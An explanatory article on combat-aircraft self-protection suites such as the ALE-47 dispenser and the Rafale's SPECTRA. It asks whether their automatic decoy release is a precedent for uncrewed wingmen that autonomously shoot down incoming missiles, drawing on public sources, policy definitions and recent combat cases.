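# Automatic self-protection in combat aircraft as a precedent for uncrewed wingmen that defend themselves

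## What are self-protection suites and uncrewed wingmen?

Most modern combat aircraft carry a self-protection suite, also called a defensive aids suite, which is a linked set of sensors, a computer, jammers and decoy dispensers that detects and counters threats to the aircraft. On a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, one part of this equipment can release flares when a sensor detects an approaching missile, without any action by the pilot. The heat of the flares can draw the missile away from the fighter.

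Air forces are also developing uncrewed wingmen, combat aircraft with nobody on board that fly with a crewed aircraft or under its direction. Suppose a wingman detects the same approaching missile and, with no human command, fires its own missile to destroy it. In both cases a computer responds to an attack in the few seconds available, but a flare only misleads the incoming missile, while the wingman's missile destroys what it hits. The question is whether militaries' long acceptance of automatic flares is a good reason for them to accept the automatic missile.

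### How a missile finds an aircraft

*Missile Countermeasures*, an introductory article on the website Aerospaceweb, divides the missile designer's work into tracking the aircraft and damaging it once the missile gets close. Flares and jammers interfere with the tracking.

A missile tracks an aircraft with its seeker, a sensor in the nose that supplies the direction to the target. In the most common guidance scheme, the missile's computer measures how fast the line from missile to aircraft is rotating and turns the missile until the rotation stops. The missile is then on a collision course, just as a ship is when it gets closer while staying on the same bearing. If the seeker supplies a false direction, the missile goes to the wrong place even when everything else on board works.

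Heat-seeking missiles track infrared radiation, which jet engines emit in large amounts. With a shoulder-fired missile, the gunner points the launcher at the aircraft while the seeker scans its narrow field of view for the strongest infrared source, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Infrared Countermeasures*. The seeker transmits no signal for the aircraft to intercept, so the crew depends on sensors that detect the missile itself, for instance by the heat of its rocket motor.

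Radar-guided missiles track radio echoes from their targets. In active homing, the missile carries its own radar transmitter; *Missile Guidance*, also on Aerospaceweb, gives the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile as an example. In semi-active homing, the missile carries only a receiver, and the fighter or ground battery that launched it has to keep a radar beam on the target until impact. A radar warning receiver on the target aircraft can detect the radar transmission in both cases.

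### Soft kill and hard kill

Soft kill means defeating a threat by misleading or blinding it, without destroying it. Against a heat-seeking missile, the usual tools are flares, which burn at least as hot as engine exhaust, and infrared jammers, which send the seeker confusing signals. Against radar, an aircraft can release chaff, a cloud of thin metallized fibers that produces its own echo, or transmit noise and false echoes. None of these methods is entirely harmless. A missile that loses its target still comes down somewhere, and flares can be a hazard themselves. Smithsonian Magazine, writing when Congress was considering missile defenses for airliners, judged jammers safer than burning flares over populated areas.

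Hard kill means physically destroying or damaging the threat, with a missile, gun or laser.

The suites on today's combat aircraft rely on soft kill. In SPECTRA, the suite on France's Rafale fighter, a central computer compares incoming signals with a threat library of known radars and missiles and activates the countermeasures, according to its developer Thales. The flare dispenser on the F/A-18 is a simpler device and a good place to see what "automatic" means in practice. BAE Systems' *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, the manufacturer's product page, advertises a dispenser that "thinks for itself". The steps are more ordinary than that. Symetrics Industries' *ALE 47*, another company's page on the same system, sets them out mode by mode:

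| Mode | Who judges that there is a threat | Who picks the decoys, pattern and timing | Who consents to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Dispenser system | Dispenser system | Dispenser system |
| Semi-automatic | Dispenser system | Dispenser system | Aircrew |
| Manual | Aircrew | Aircrew, from preprogrammed responses | Aircrew |

A bypass mode lets the crew release decoys if the programmer fails.

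Labels such as "semi-automatic" and "automatic" can mean different things on different aircraft, so they are weak evidence of whether the crew or the system releases the decoys. *TM 1-1520-240-10*, a US Army manual for the Chinook helicopter, gives both settings the same description. In either one, the dispenser releases decoys "without operator action" once the helicopter's missile detector registers a threat.

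### The wingman and its data link

The pilot of a crewed fighter gives an uncrewed wingman tasks instead of flying it, according to Airbus, which is developing wingmen for the German Air Force. If the pilot orders it to scan a sector, the wingman chooses its flight path, operates its sensors and sends its findings back to the cockpit. Its operators decide how much it may do without human intervention. In one example from Airbus, a Eurofighter pilot orders the wingman to take out an air-defense position, and the wingman flies deep into enemy territory and destroys the position with a guided missile.

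The US Air Force calls its uncrewed wingmen collaborative combat aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service, the missions the Air Force has in mind for them include air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare and reconnaissance. It also wants them to enlarge the fighter fleet at lower cost and to protect pilots, since no pilot dies when one is shot down.

Trials have given some idea of how pilots and uncrewed wingmen work together. In one simulated fight beyond visual range, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58 drones under autonomous control. The testers mainly wanted to know how a pilot copes with managing the fighter and several drones at once, according to Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness*. They had found it easier to build the AI agents than to fit autonomy to older hardware and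 data links. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* describes a May 2026 test in which a pilot in a parked F-35 used a tablet to send maneuver orders to an airborne drone.

All of these orders travel by radio. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the link to a human operator as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, and says that electronic warfare, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can cut it.

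Whether jamming succeeds depends largely on how strong the jammer's signal is at the receiver compared with the signal it is trying to block. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a wingman is 100 kilometers from its fighter and 10 kilometers from an enemy jammer of equal power, the jammer's signal arrives a hundred times stronger than the fighter's. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency offset some of this advantage. The wingman's position still tends to favor the jammer, because much of the wingman's purpose is to fly ahead of the fighter, toward the enemy.

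The Earth's curvature limits radio links most at low altitude. The signals travel in nearly straight lines, so the horizon blocks them beyond roughly 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. A fighter at 10,000 meters can reach a wingman at 150 meters from about 460 kilometers away, while a ground station with a 10-meter mast can reach it from only a little over 60 kilometers. Hills shorten both distances. A relay through a satellite or another aircraft can extend the link past the horizon, but it gives the enemy another link to jam.

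Many of today's drones crash or drift off course when they lose their data link. A wingman that plans its own route can avoid this, and Airbus expects its aircraft to carry on even without satellite navigation. But without the link, the pilot cannot approve or refuse the wingman's actions. Even a working link may be too slow. If sensors detect a missile 10 kilometers away and it travels a kilometer per second, it arrives in ten seconds. In that time, the warning has to reach the fighter, the pilot has to take it in, and the answer has to get back to the wingman.

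### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by whether a person or the machine selects the target. Its 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines the terms. According to CSIS, the president ordered the department in a June 2026 memorandum to update the directive within 90 days.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A common example is a fire-and-forget missile such as the AMRAAM. The pilot selects an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which uses its own radar to guide itself through the last part of the flight. The missile counts as semi-autonomous only if the crew follows tactics that make it as likely as possible that, when this radar switches on, the only targets within its reach are the ones the operator chose.

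An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone has arguably met that definition since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It detects enemy radars by their transmissions and attacks them without needing an operator to choose which one.

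An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement. A familiar example is the Phalanx gun on many warships, which in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at an incoming missile while a sailor at a console can halt it. The Department of Defense counts such weapons as fully autonomous because no person selects the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) more loosely describes the human as "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one and "out of the loop" with an autonomous one.

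"Semi-autonomous" is easy to confuse with the flare dispenser's "semi-automatic", but the two terms put the human decision at nearly opposite ends of the process. A semi-automatic dispenser works out the response and releases it only once the crew consents, whereas a human chooses the target for a semi-autonomous missile before the missile completes the attack.

A wingman's classification depends on what its pilot has done. If the pilot sees a particular missile on the display and orders the wingman to shoot it down, the weapon is semi-autonomous. An order before takeoff to shoot any approaching missile seems to make the wingman an autonomous weapon system, and an operator-supervised one if somebody can stop it. The directive requires a specific target group to be discrete, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, and excludes general classes of target, which "any incoming missile"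 looks very much like.

Jamming complicates this result because the definition of operator supervision depends on how the system was designed. If jamming cut the link, the system would probably still be classed as operator-supervised, even though the operator could no longer supervise it. The department lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to minimize both the chance of failures and their consequences.

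The same hardware can also fall into different categories. The defense company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator decides whether to engage, which in practice makes the drone semi-autonomous. Just Security sensibly concludes that autonomy depends partly on a military's choice to allow it, so a wingman's specifications alone will not determine its category.

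### Three senses of precedent

Automatic flare dispensers could be called a precedent for uncrewed wingmen that defend themselves in a technical, political or legal sense, and evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

A technical precedent exists when a technology has been shown to work. BAE Systems states that its dispenser is proven in battle and that customers in 30 countries have installed more than 4,000 of them on 37 types of platform. These manufacturer's figures count sales, not how many missiles the flares defeated or how often the dispenser released flares when there was no missile. Even a perfect record would show only that a machine can detect a missile and time a decoy. The detection also applies to a wingman, but there would need to be separate evidence that a wingman can shoot the missile down.

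A political precedent exists when governments have accepted a practice. The sales figures are stronger evidence here, since 30 countries have bought equipment with an automatic mode, but those countries accepted the automatic release of decoys. Weapons that select their own targets have met more opposition. The Congressional Research Service counts approximately 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The Harpy had been around for decades by then, so the existence of a working weapon does not ensure its acceptance. However, those calls cover far more than defense against missiles, and a government could support a ban while allowing a wingman that shoots only at incoming weapons.

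A legal precedent exists when a rule permits the practice. The rule may be a treaty that binds many states or an order that binds one country's forces, and the two carry very different weight. The Congressional Research Service points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. But this is one military's internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, and it does not settle what international law allows.

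## How does a suite such as SPECTRA respond without waiting for the pilot?

The Rafale's self-protection suite, SPECTRA, is named after a French phrase for protecting the aircraft and evading fire control, the radars and computers that aim weapons at it. Its makers describe fairly openly how the suite gets from sensing a threat to countering it, but they are vaguer about the pilot's part. *SPECTRA*, the current product page from the suite's developer, Thales, credits fast reactions to "the pilot and the system", while *Detect and pursue*, from the Rafale's builder, Dassault Aviation, mentions only the pilot.

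The best public evidence for an automatic response comes from the missile maker MBDA, Thales's partner on the suite. In an announcement published in Al Defaiya (2010), MBDA said that its new infrared missile detector, the DDM NG, gives so few false alarms that a suite such as SPECTRA can use it to automate the sequence of countermeasures. MBDA evidently expected the suite to act alone at least some of the time. How French or Indian pilots set it in combat is not public. The French forces publish very little about SPECTRA. A 2021 leaflet, Ministère des Armées' *Dassault Rafale F3-R*, only lists it among the systems that one version of the Rafale improved.

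### From signal to threat

SPECTRA has radar warning receivers, laser warning detectors and an infrared missile detector. The infrared detector uses two sensors with fish-eye lenses to cover every direction around the aircraft, and it transmits nothing. MBDA traces the technology to French nuclear bombers, which had to fly deep into enemy territory without revealing themselves.

An aircraft's radar warning receiver can usually detect a radar before the radar detects the aircraft. The radar's signal weakens on the way out, and the echo weakens by the same factor again on the way back, so the radar has to detect a far fainter signal than the one that reaches the aircraft.

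To find the radar's direction, SPECTRA uses interferometry, according to Thales. Two antennas a short distance apart receive the same wave. Unless the radar is straight ahead of the pair, the wave reaches one antenna slightly before the other, and the two signals are out of step by

Δφ = 360° × (d / λ) × sin θ

where d is the distance between the antennas, λ is the wavelength and θ is the angle between the radar and straight ahead. Take a 10-gigahertz radar, whose waves are 3 centimeters long, and antennas 1.5 centimeters apart. A phase difference of 90° then puts the radar 30° to one side.

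Placing the antennas farther apart gives finer measurements. When a radar moves from straight ahead to one degree off, the phase difference changes by about 3° if the antennas are 1.5 centimeters apart and by about 63° if they are 30 centimeters apart. But phase starts again from zero after 360°, so the wide pair gives the same reading for directions roughly 6° apart. Designers can therefore use a narrow pair to find the rough direction and a wide pair to refine it.

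Thales also mentions passive ranging, which measures distance without transmitting. One way to do this is to compare bearings as the aircraft moves. A Rafale flying at 250 meters per second covers 2.5 kilometers in ten seconds, which shifts the bearing of a ground radar 50 kilometers off its wing by almost 3°. An error of a tenth of a degree in measuring that shift would make the estimated distance wrong by nearly 2 kilometers. An enemy fighter is harder to locate this way because it moves too.

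The central computer compares the signal with the threat library. This kind of comparison can use features such as the radar's frequency, pulse length, pulse interval and sweep pattern. The match can also indicate how urgent the threat is, because a search radar typically sweeps past every few seconds, whereas a radar guiding a missile keeps returning to its target or stays on it.

The computer also fuses the data, combining reports from different sensors into one picture. If a guidance radar and a burst of infrared appear in the same direction at the same moment, they probably belong to one attack, and together they justify more confidence than either would alone. The Rafale adds data from its own radar, its optical sensors, the infrared seekers of its missiles, and other aircraft, according to Dassault Aviation's *The sheer power of multisensor data fusion*. The resulting tracks can also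 help the crew aim weapons. Thales states that the computer prioritizes the countermeasures, but Thales does not give the rule. Time to impact is an obvious candidate, since a missile five seconds away is more urgent than a search radar 100 kilometers away.

### Jamming, decoys and maneuver

For radar threats, Thales lists a digital frequency memory, which digitizes an incoming radar pulse and stores a copy. A modern radar compares echoes with the pulse it transmitted and suppresses much of what does not match, so jamming it with plain noise is inefficient compared with using the stored copy, which does match.

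A jammer can alter the copy before sending it back. Radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and each microsecond of added delay makes the target appear 150 meters farther away. In a common technique called range-gate pull-off, the jammer first returns the copy with almost no delay and at higher power than the real echo, so that the radar tracks the stronger signal. It then gradually lengthens the delay, and the radar follows the false echo away from the aircraft. When the jammer stops transmitting, the radar is left tracking a point where there is no aircraft. The stored copy of the signal makes this technique possible, though SPECTRA's actual techniques are secret.

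SPECTRA transmits its jamming through phased antennas, which steer a beam electronically. Thales says that concentrating the signal in one sector makes the jamming more effective and harder for enemy sensors to detect. A jammer that broadcast in every direction would reveal the aircraft to anyone with a suitable receiver.

The automatic behavior of an older American jammer, the ALQ-136, is better documented publicly. According to a US Army pamphlet on the Federation of American Scientists website, it starts jamming once it has identified and verified a threat signal, stops when the signal disappears, and then continues receiving and analyzing.

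Decoys often work better if the aircraft also maneuvers. A cloud of chaff slows down almost at once, so a radar that measures speed can distinguish it from a fast aircraft. If the pilot turns side-on to the radar, the aircraft is briefly neither approaching nor receding, and its echo looks more like the chaff's. When the aircraft releases a flare, a heat-seeking missile at first detects both the flare and the engine. The missile may follow the hotter flare as it drops behind, and a turn helps to separate the two. Thales lists maneuvers and combined actions among SPECTRA's responses, though the pilot presumably still does the steering.

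### Decisions people make beforehand

SPECTRA's automatic responses follow choices that people made earlier, chiefly what to put in its threat library. Dassault Aviation advertises that users can define and update their own libraries without outside help, so Indian Rafales may respond to a given radar differently from French ones. The suite also records what it detects. According to Thales, specialists at a ground center analyze the recording after landing and revise the library for later missions.

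The US Army's Chinook helicopter manual, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, describes similar preparation for the ALE-47 dispenser. Technicians load a mission data file listing the types of decoy on board, how many to release and in what order. When the missile detector reports a threat, a processor uses this file to work out the response and sends firing commands to two sequencers. The sequencers choose a dispenser that holds the right decoy and send the electrical pulse that ejects it. They also count the remaining cartridges and register misfires.

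In flight, the crew mainly chooses the mode. On the Chinook, manual mode has four stored programs to choose from. The helicopter's maintenance manual, *TM 55-1520-240-23-10*, confirms that the missile detector can trigger a release in both semi-automatic and automatic modes, although Symetrics Industries describes semi-automatic mode as requiring the crew's consent. The crew can prevent such a release with a separate switch that cuts the detector's input to the dispenser.

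### A five-second budget

BAE Systems, which sells the ALE-47, says the automatic mode gives the most protection. Arithmetic supports this for missiles fired from close range. A heat-seeking missile that is launched from 3 kilometers away and averages 600 meters per second arrives in five seconds. The other times below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Step | Pilot releases the flares | Dispenser releases the flares |
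|---|---|---|
| Sensor detects the missile and confirms it | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Decision and release | 2.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Flare ignites and draws the seeker away | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Time left before impact | 1.0 s | 2.9 s |

A pilot who is paying attention succeeds here with a second to spare. One second spent looking at a map or talking on the radio would use up that margin.

The shortest launch distance at which the flares still work is the missile's speed multiplied by the total response time. That is 600 × 4.0, or 2,400 meters, for the pilot and 600 × 2.1, or 1,260 meters, for the automatic dispenser. Between those distances only the automatic release is fast enough, and closer than 1,260 meters both are too slow.

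The case for automation is much weaker when the warning comes early. A missile that flies 200 kilometers at an average of one kilometer per second takes more than three minutes to arrive. Even if the suite detects the missile only when its radar seeker switches on, say 15 kilometers out, the crew has 15 seconds, which is ample time for a two-second decision. Because the crew can respond only after detection, a fast missile detected early can leave them more time than a slow one detected late.

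### How the automatic response fails

A missile detector can mistake sunlight glinting off water, a fire or an explosion on the ground for a missile. MBDA, which makes the Rafale's detector, calls its false-alarm rate very low, but that is not a measured rate. Aviation Week's *MBDA Reveals Images From New Missile Warner* reports that the detector replaced an earlier one partly to reduce false alarms.

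False alarms can outnumber real attacks even when the detector is good, because real attacks are rare. Suppose a detector gives one false alarm every ten flight hours, and the aircraft meets one real missile every thousand hours. In a thousand hours, the dispenser then releases flares about 101 times, 100 of them because of false alarms. An air force can accept that because a wasted flare costs little.

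False alarms become a serious problem when they empty the dispensers. The Chinook carries up to 120 cartridges in four dispensers. If each response uses four cartridges, the helicopter can respond 30 times. A crew would hardly notice the flares lost to one false alarm every ten hours, but one every ten minutes would empty the dispensers in five hours, leaving no flares for the next missile. The crew could cut the detector's input to save the remaining flares, but would then have to spot missiles unaided.

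Unknown signals cause a different kind of failure. If a radar's signal matches nothing in the library, the suite has no specific response ready, and if the signal resembles the wrong entry, the suite may use the wrong jamming. Militaries exploit this by reserving some radar settings for wartime. SPECTRA's recordings help with the next mission once specialists have analyzed them, but they do little for the crew that first meets the new signal.

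The suite can also fail after identifying the missile correctly, because its decoys may no longer work. Lacroix, a French flare maker, told JED (2025), an electronic warfare journal, that a new generation of shoulder-fired missiles has made existing flares less effective. These missiles combine infrared and ultraviolet sensing and form an image of the target, so a hot point of light is less likely to fool them. Lacroix was presenting its own new decoys and had a reason to stress the problem, but the technical explanation is sound. An automatic dispenser would release outdated flares faster than a pilot could, but that would not make them more effective.

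Flares released in the wrong place can burn people or start fires. On the Chinook, a safety pin cuts the firing current while it is inserted, which protects ground crews from an accidental release. The pin is out in flight, and the mode descriptions in the Chinook manual include no check on what is below the helicopter. Keeping flares away from a village or a dry forest therefore depends on which mode the crew chooses and where they fly.

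### Libya, 2011

SPECTRA's makers cite the 2011 Libyan campaign as proof that it works in combat. Issue 15 of Dassault Aviation's *Fox Three*, a magazine that the Rafale's manufacturers publish, reports that French crews flew all their missions without support from dedicated jamming aircraft or aircraft assigned to suppress air defenses. It credits SPECTRA for this and claims that the Rafale "literally disappeared" from Libyan radar screens, but it doesn't describe any missile that the suite defeated.

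Independent accounts support part of the story. Anrig (2014), in *Allied Air Power over Libya*, dates the first French strikes to the afternoon of 19 March and the American and British cruise missile attack on Libya's air defenses to that night. Drape (2012), in *Building Partnership Capacity*, gives the same order and judges the risk to the French crews considerable. The French went on to fly more than 5,000 sorties without losing an aircraft. Drape, a US Air Force colonel, praises the Rafale for its reconnaissance pod, data link and weapons, but does not mention SPECTRA in his description of the aircraft.

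A campaign without losses is weak evidence for the suite if the enemy could hardly shoot. Olivier Dujardin of CF2R, a French intelligence research center, makes this argument in Theatrum Belli's *La France a-t-elle la capacité d’entrer en premier sur un théâtre d’opération ?*. Libya's missile systems dated from the late 1950s to the early 1970s and had never been modernized, their crews had little training, and suitable countermeasures already existed. Dujardin adds that the missile sites French aircraft struck on 29 and 30 March were already inactive, which makes the magazine's boast that Rafales destroyed Libyan batteries somewhat less impressive. His article places the cruise missiles before the air raids, contrary to Anrig and Drape, but that does not affect his point about the age of the Libyan equipment.

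Dujardin's account of the 1999 Kosovo war offers better evidence for self-protection suites in general. Serbian forces fired more than 800 anti-aircraft missiles and shot down two aircraft, and Dujardin credits the coalition's suites with defeating most of the other missiles. The coalition also flew 4,397 missions against Serbian radars, so the suites were not the only reason for the low losses. Still, both campaigns are consistent with the expectation that a library works well against weapons its compilers have had decades to study.

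### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025, Indian Rafales faced Pakistani fighters carrying a much newer weapon, the Chinese-made PL-15E air-to-air missile. Pakistan claimed to have shot down three Rafales, and there is good evidence for one. Photographs show debris in Indian-controlled territory marked "Rafale" and "BS 001", according to a Washington Post analysis cited by the Modern War Institute. The Aviationist (2025) also mentions engine debris and a French-made MICA missile still on its pylon. Justin Bronk, an air power expert at the London think tank RUSI, counts one Rafale among several Indian losses, Small Wars Journal (2025) reports. The head of the French armed forces later confirmed one Rafale loss, according to *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网.

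India has admitted losing aircraft but not how many. Indian media have since offered evidence that the Rafale fleet is intact. IANS's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026) cites an Indian Air Force tender that covers the full fleet. In December 2026, the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi published photographs, said to date from August, of a Rafale numbered BS-001 in flight. Neither is conclusive, since a tender can list the number of aircraft a country bought rather than the number it still has, and a ground crew can repaint a tail number.

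Evidence for the larger Pakistani claim is no stronger. Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) reports that the aviation publisher FlightGlobal lists 32 active Indian Rafales in its latest directory, down from 35 a year earlier. But FlightGlobal gives no reason for the change. 观察者网 explains that FlightGlobal's figures rest mainly on sightings, flight tracking and public documents, so an aircraft missing from the count may be in a hangar where nobody has seen it recently.

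Within two weeks, Marc Chavent, a French member of parliament, blamed SPECTRA in a written question to the government, *Rafale, SPECTRA et LPI* (Chavent, 2025). He stated that the suite had apparently neither detected nor disrupted the attack. LPI stands for low probability of intercept, a property of radars that spread their energy over time and many frequencies. Such a radar can add up the faint echoes because its computer has the transmitted pattern. A warning receiver without the pattern may register only noise, so the target loses its usual advantage of detecting the radar first. Chavent's explanation is technically plausible, but he cites unnamed analysts and intelligence and offers no data from the aircraft.

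Indian officials gave Reuters a different explanation, saying the pilots believed they were outside the missile's range, which Indian intelligence put at around 150 kilometers, according to the version of the report in Dawn. RNZ (2025) reports that Pakistani officials say the missile came from about 200 kilometers away, and Indian officials say even farther. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* gives a similar explanation, an underestimate of Pakistani missile ranges. Pakistan also says it attacked Indian systems electronically, though Indian officials dispute the effect.

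These explanations are compatible, and none of them establishes what SPECTRA did. The suite may have given no warning, warned pilots who thought they were safe, or tried to jam the missile and failed. India's threat library may have lacked the missile's radar seeker, in which case part of the fault would lie with the people who compiled it. The loss is good evidence that a Rafale with SPECTRA can be shot down, but it reveals little about how often the suite works. Bronk believes that Pakistan fired a large number of PL-15Es, most of which must have missed, but the public record does not show how many missed because of jamming and how many because the pilots fired from too far away, so no success rate can be calculated.

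### Upgrades and machine learning

The Rafale's F4 version includes an upgraded SPECTRA. Withington's *Rafale F4 to get upgraded SPECTRA fire control radar avoidance system*, published by the defense publisher Janes in 2019, reported that the makers had released few details. Outsiders believe the existing suite covers radar frequencies from 2 to 20 gigahertz, or perhaps up to 40. Some speculated that the upgrade would extend coverage into the millimeter-wave band, from 30 to 300 gigahertz, where radars produce very detailed images at short range.

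Less is known about SPECTRA on the later F5 version. Chavent asked whether the F5 would include a substantial redesign of the suite to deal with newer radars and missiles, and the National Assembly's website still showed no answer in November 2025. At a conference covered by Jennings (2022) in *IFC 2022*, a French colonel announced that France plans to give the Rafale a dedicated capability against air defenses from 2030.

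Machine learning could help with signals that match no library entry. A trained classifier would estimate which known radars a new signal most resembles, so the suite could try a countermeasure during the first encounter. Errors would be harder to trace, because a classifier's mistake may have no single cause that engineers can fix, whereas a wrong library match comes from an entry they can find and correct. Thales's current page on SPECTRA still describes a comparison with a library and does not mention machine learning.

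The nearest public example on a Rafale came in July 2026, when Dassault Aviation and Harmattan AI demonstrated an F4 working with an uncrewed aircraft. The drone's electronic warfare payload detected, identified and located a distant air-defense radar, according to The Week's *Rafale fighter jet gets major electronic warfare upgrade* (2026). The drone then passed the radar's position to the Rafale, which simulated the strike. The recognition took place outside SPECTRA, so the trial is not evidence that the suite has changed, but it did put the first half of the chain, from detecting a signal to locating the threat, on an aircraft with no pilot.

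## Can an aircraft shoot down a missile fired at it?

In 1983, a laser on a converted US Air Force tanker shot down five Sidewinder air-to-air missiles over California. This showed that an aircraft can destroy a missile in flight, at least on a test range and with equipment so large that it needs a tanker to carry it. No air force has publicly fielded a fighter with a weapon built for this purpose, though the US Air Force has been trying to develop such a weapon for more than a decade. Many fighters already carry a short-range German missile that its maker advertises as able to hit other missiles.

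Hard kill is attractive because it depends much less on knowing how the incoming missile works. Jamming has to suit the seeker, and some newer missiles have seekers that use two frequency bands. Aviation Week's *Raytheon To Build Mini-Missile Interceptor For Aircraft Self-Defense* explains that if the aircraft jams one band, the seeker can switch to the other. An interceptor would work against either band, or against an infrared seeker. But unlike a flare, it has to hit a small, very fast object.

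### From detection to impact

A flare dispenser needs little more than a warning, but an interceptor has to reach the same point as the missile at the same instant. The aircraft therefore also has to track the missile, measuring its position repeatedly to work out its speed and course. An infrared sensor measures direction well, but a single measurement doesn't give the distance. Radar does, but the enemy can detect its transmissions.

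The computer then predicts where the interceptor and the missile will meet. The missile's nearly constant bearing helps, but the prediction still goes out of date quickly. A missile that turns at ten times the acceleration of gravity for two seconds ends up almost 200 meters from its original path. The survey *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) describes research on estimating the missile's guidance method from its movements, so that the interceptor wastes less effort on corrections.

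After launch, the interceptor has to get clear of the aircraft and turn toward the missile, which may be coming from behind. The interceptor's own seeker guides it through the last part of the flight. If the two approach each other at 1,700 meters per second, the gap shrinks by 1.7 meters every thousandth of a second. A hit-to-kill interceptor, which has no explosive warhead, has to hit the missile directly. An explosive warhead with a proximity fuse can work from a near miss, but the fuse has to act fast, because a missile 3 meters long passes in less than two thousandths of a second.

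### What a request for approval would cost

Suppose a missile approaches a wingman at 1,000 meters per second and the wingman's interceptor flies out at 700, both measured relative to the wingman. The distance from the wingman at which they meet is

d = 700 × (D − 1,000 × t) / 1,700

where D is the distance at which the wingman detects the missile, in meters, and t is the delay before launch, in seconds. With detection at 10 kilometers and launch after 2 seconds, the missile is 8 kilometers away when the interceptor leaves. They meet 4.7 seconds later, about 3.3 kilometers from the wingman. Each further second of delay brings the meeting point about 0.4 kilometers closer.

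Now suppose the wingman has to ask a pilot for permission, and that this takes five seconds, including the time to send the warning and receive the answer.

| Missile detected at | Meeting point, launch after 2 s | Meeting point, launch after 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.2 km | None: the missile has already hit |
| 10 km | 3.3 km | 1.2 km |
| 20 km | 7.4 km | 5.4 km |

At 10 kilometers, permission still arrives in time for an intercept, but probably not for a second try. If the first interceptor misses at 3.3 kilometers and the wingman takes one second to notice and fire again, the second meets the missile about 0.9 kilometers out. After a miss at 1.2 kilometers, the same delay means the second interceptor meets the missile only 100 meters from the wingman, where debris alone could destroy the aircraft. The wingman could instead fire two interceptors together, but that uses up two even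 when the first would have hit.

The bottom row of the table probably overstates what the interceptor can do, because a very small missile may not be able to fly 7 kilometers. If it can reach only 3 kilometers, the wingman should hold fire until the incoming missile is about 7.3 kilometers away. With detection at 20 kilometers, the wingman has almost 13 seconds before it should fire, so a five-second request for permission would not delay the launch. The argument that there is no time to ask therefore holds only when detection is late, much as with flares. These figures ignore the time an interceptor needs to accelerate, which makes late launches worse than the table suggests.

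### Small interceptor missiles

The US Air Force's Miniature Self-Defense Munition came to public attention in 2015. The Air Force planned a hit-to-kill missile about a meter long, a third as long as a Sidewinder, with a cheap seeker that transmits nothing. Australian outlet ADBR says it is meant to protect tankers, radar aircraft and large transports from missiles in the last phase of their flight. In July 2020, the Air Force gave Raytheon a contract worth up to $375 million for a missile ready for flight tests, with work due to finish in October 2023, according to The War Zone's *Tiny Missile Interceptor To Defend Aircraft Against Enemy Missile Attacks Moves Forward*.

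That date passed with no public record of a flight, though Raytheon may have flown the interceptor in secret. In February 2026, The War Zone's *Mini Missiles Used To Shoot Down Incoming Missiles Eyed For USAF Tanker* noted that the company did not appear to have shown even a concept for it.

The Air Force is still interested in interceptors. Kevin Stamey, who runs its tanker and transport programs, confirmed in an interview on 10 February 2026 that it was considering them for five types of aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force develops hard-kill missile defense for KC-135 and KC-46*. He called them a last line of protection for when everything else has failed. The Air Force has since asked for $68 million for fiscal year 2027 to develop what it calls Large Aircraft Survivability Systems, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Arm Tanker, Cargo Aircraft with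 Active Defenses* reports. The magazine puts the planned total at over half a billion dollars through 2031, while Trimble's *Kinetic Self-Defense Proposed For U.S. Airlifters, Tankers* gives $508 million over three years.

Sandboxx's *Air Force wants to arm cargo and tanker aircraft against missiles* describes a planned system in which onboard processors would pass an incoming missile's track to either jammers or interceptors. One computer would have both soft kill (jamming) and hard kill (interception) available. The funding is for large aircraft, which have much more room than a wingman for sensors and perhaps for reloading in flight.

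In Europe, MBDA has a similar concept for future fighters. Janes (2019) described an infrared-guided, hit-to-kill missile less than a meter long and weighing about 10 kilograms, which MBDA was studying with Leonardo and BAE Systems for Britain's planned Tempest fighter. According to Valpolini's *Future air-to-air effectors and self-defence systems*, MBDA wants to build the launchers into the airframe to preserve the aircraft's stealth, and it has already approached aircraft manufacturers about this. An aircraft would carry at least four interceptors, and six or eight would protect it much better. Eight would weigh about 80 kilograms without launchers and sensors, roughly as much as one Sidewinder.

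In FORCE's *MBDA Unveils its Vision of Future Air Systems*, MBDA says the interceptor takes over when decoys and jamming "are no longer sufficient". None of these accounts reports a test firing. Valpolini gives a horizon of 2040 or later, long after the first uncrewed wingmen will enter service.

### Missiles that fighters already carry

Germany's Diehl Defence makes the IRIS-T, a short-range infrared missile for the Eurofighter, Gripen, F-16 and other fighters. Diehl's *Guided Missiles* states that the missile can engage targets behind the aircraft and intercept enemy missiles. The claim is plausible, since the IRIS-T is very agile and has a radar proximity fuse. But Diehl gives no test results, hit rate or conditions, either there or on its current website, which repeats the claim. A missile that can hit another missile under favorable conditions may still be a poor defense if the pilot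 has to notice the attack, point out the target and fire within a few seconds.

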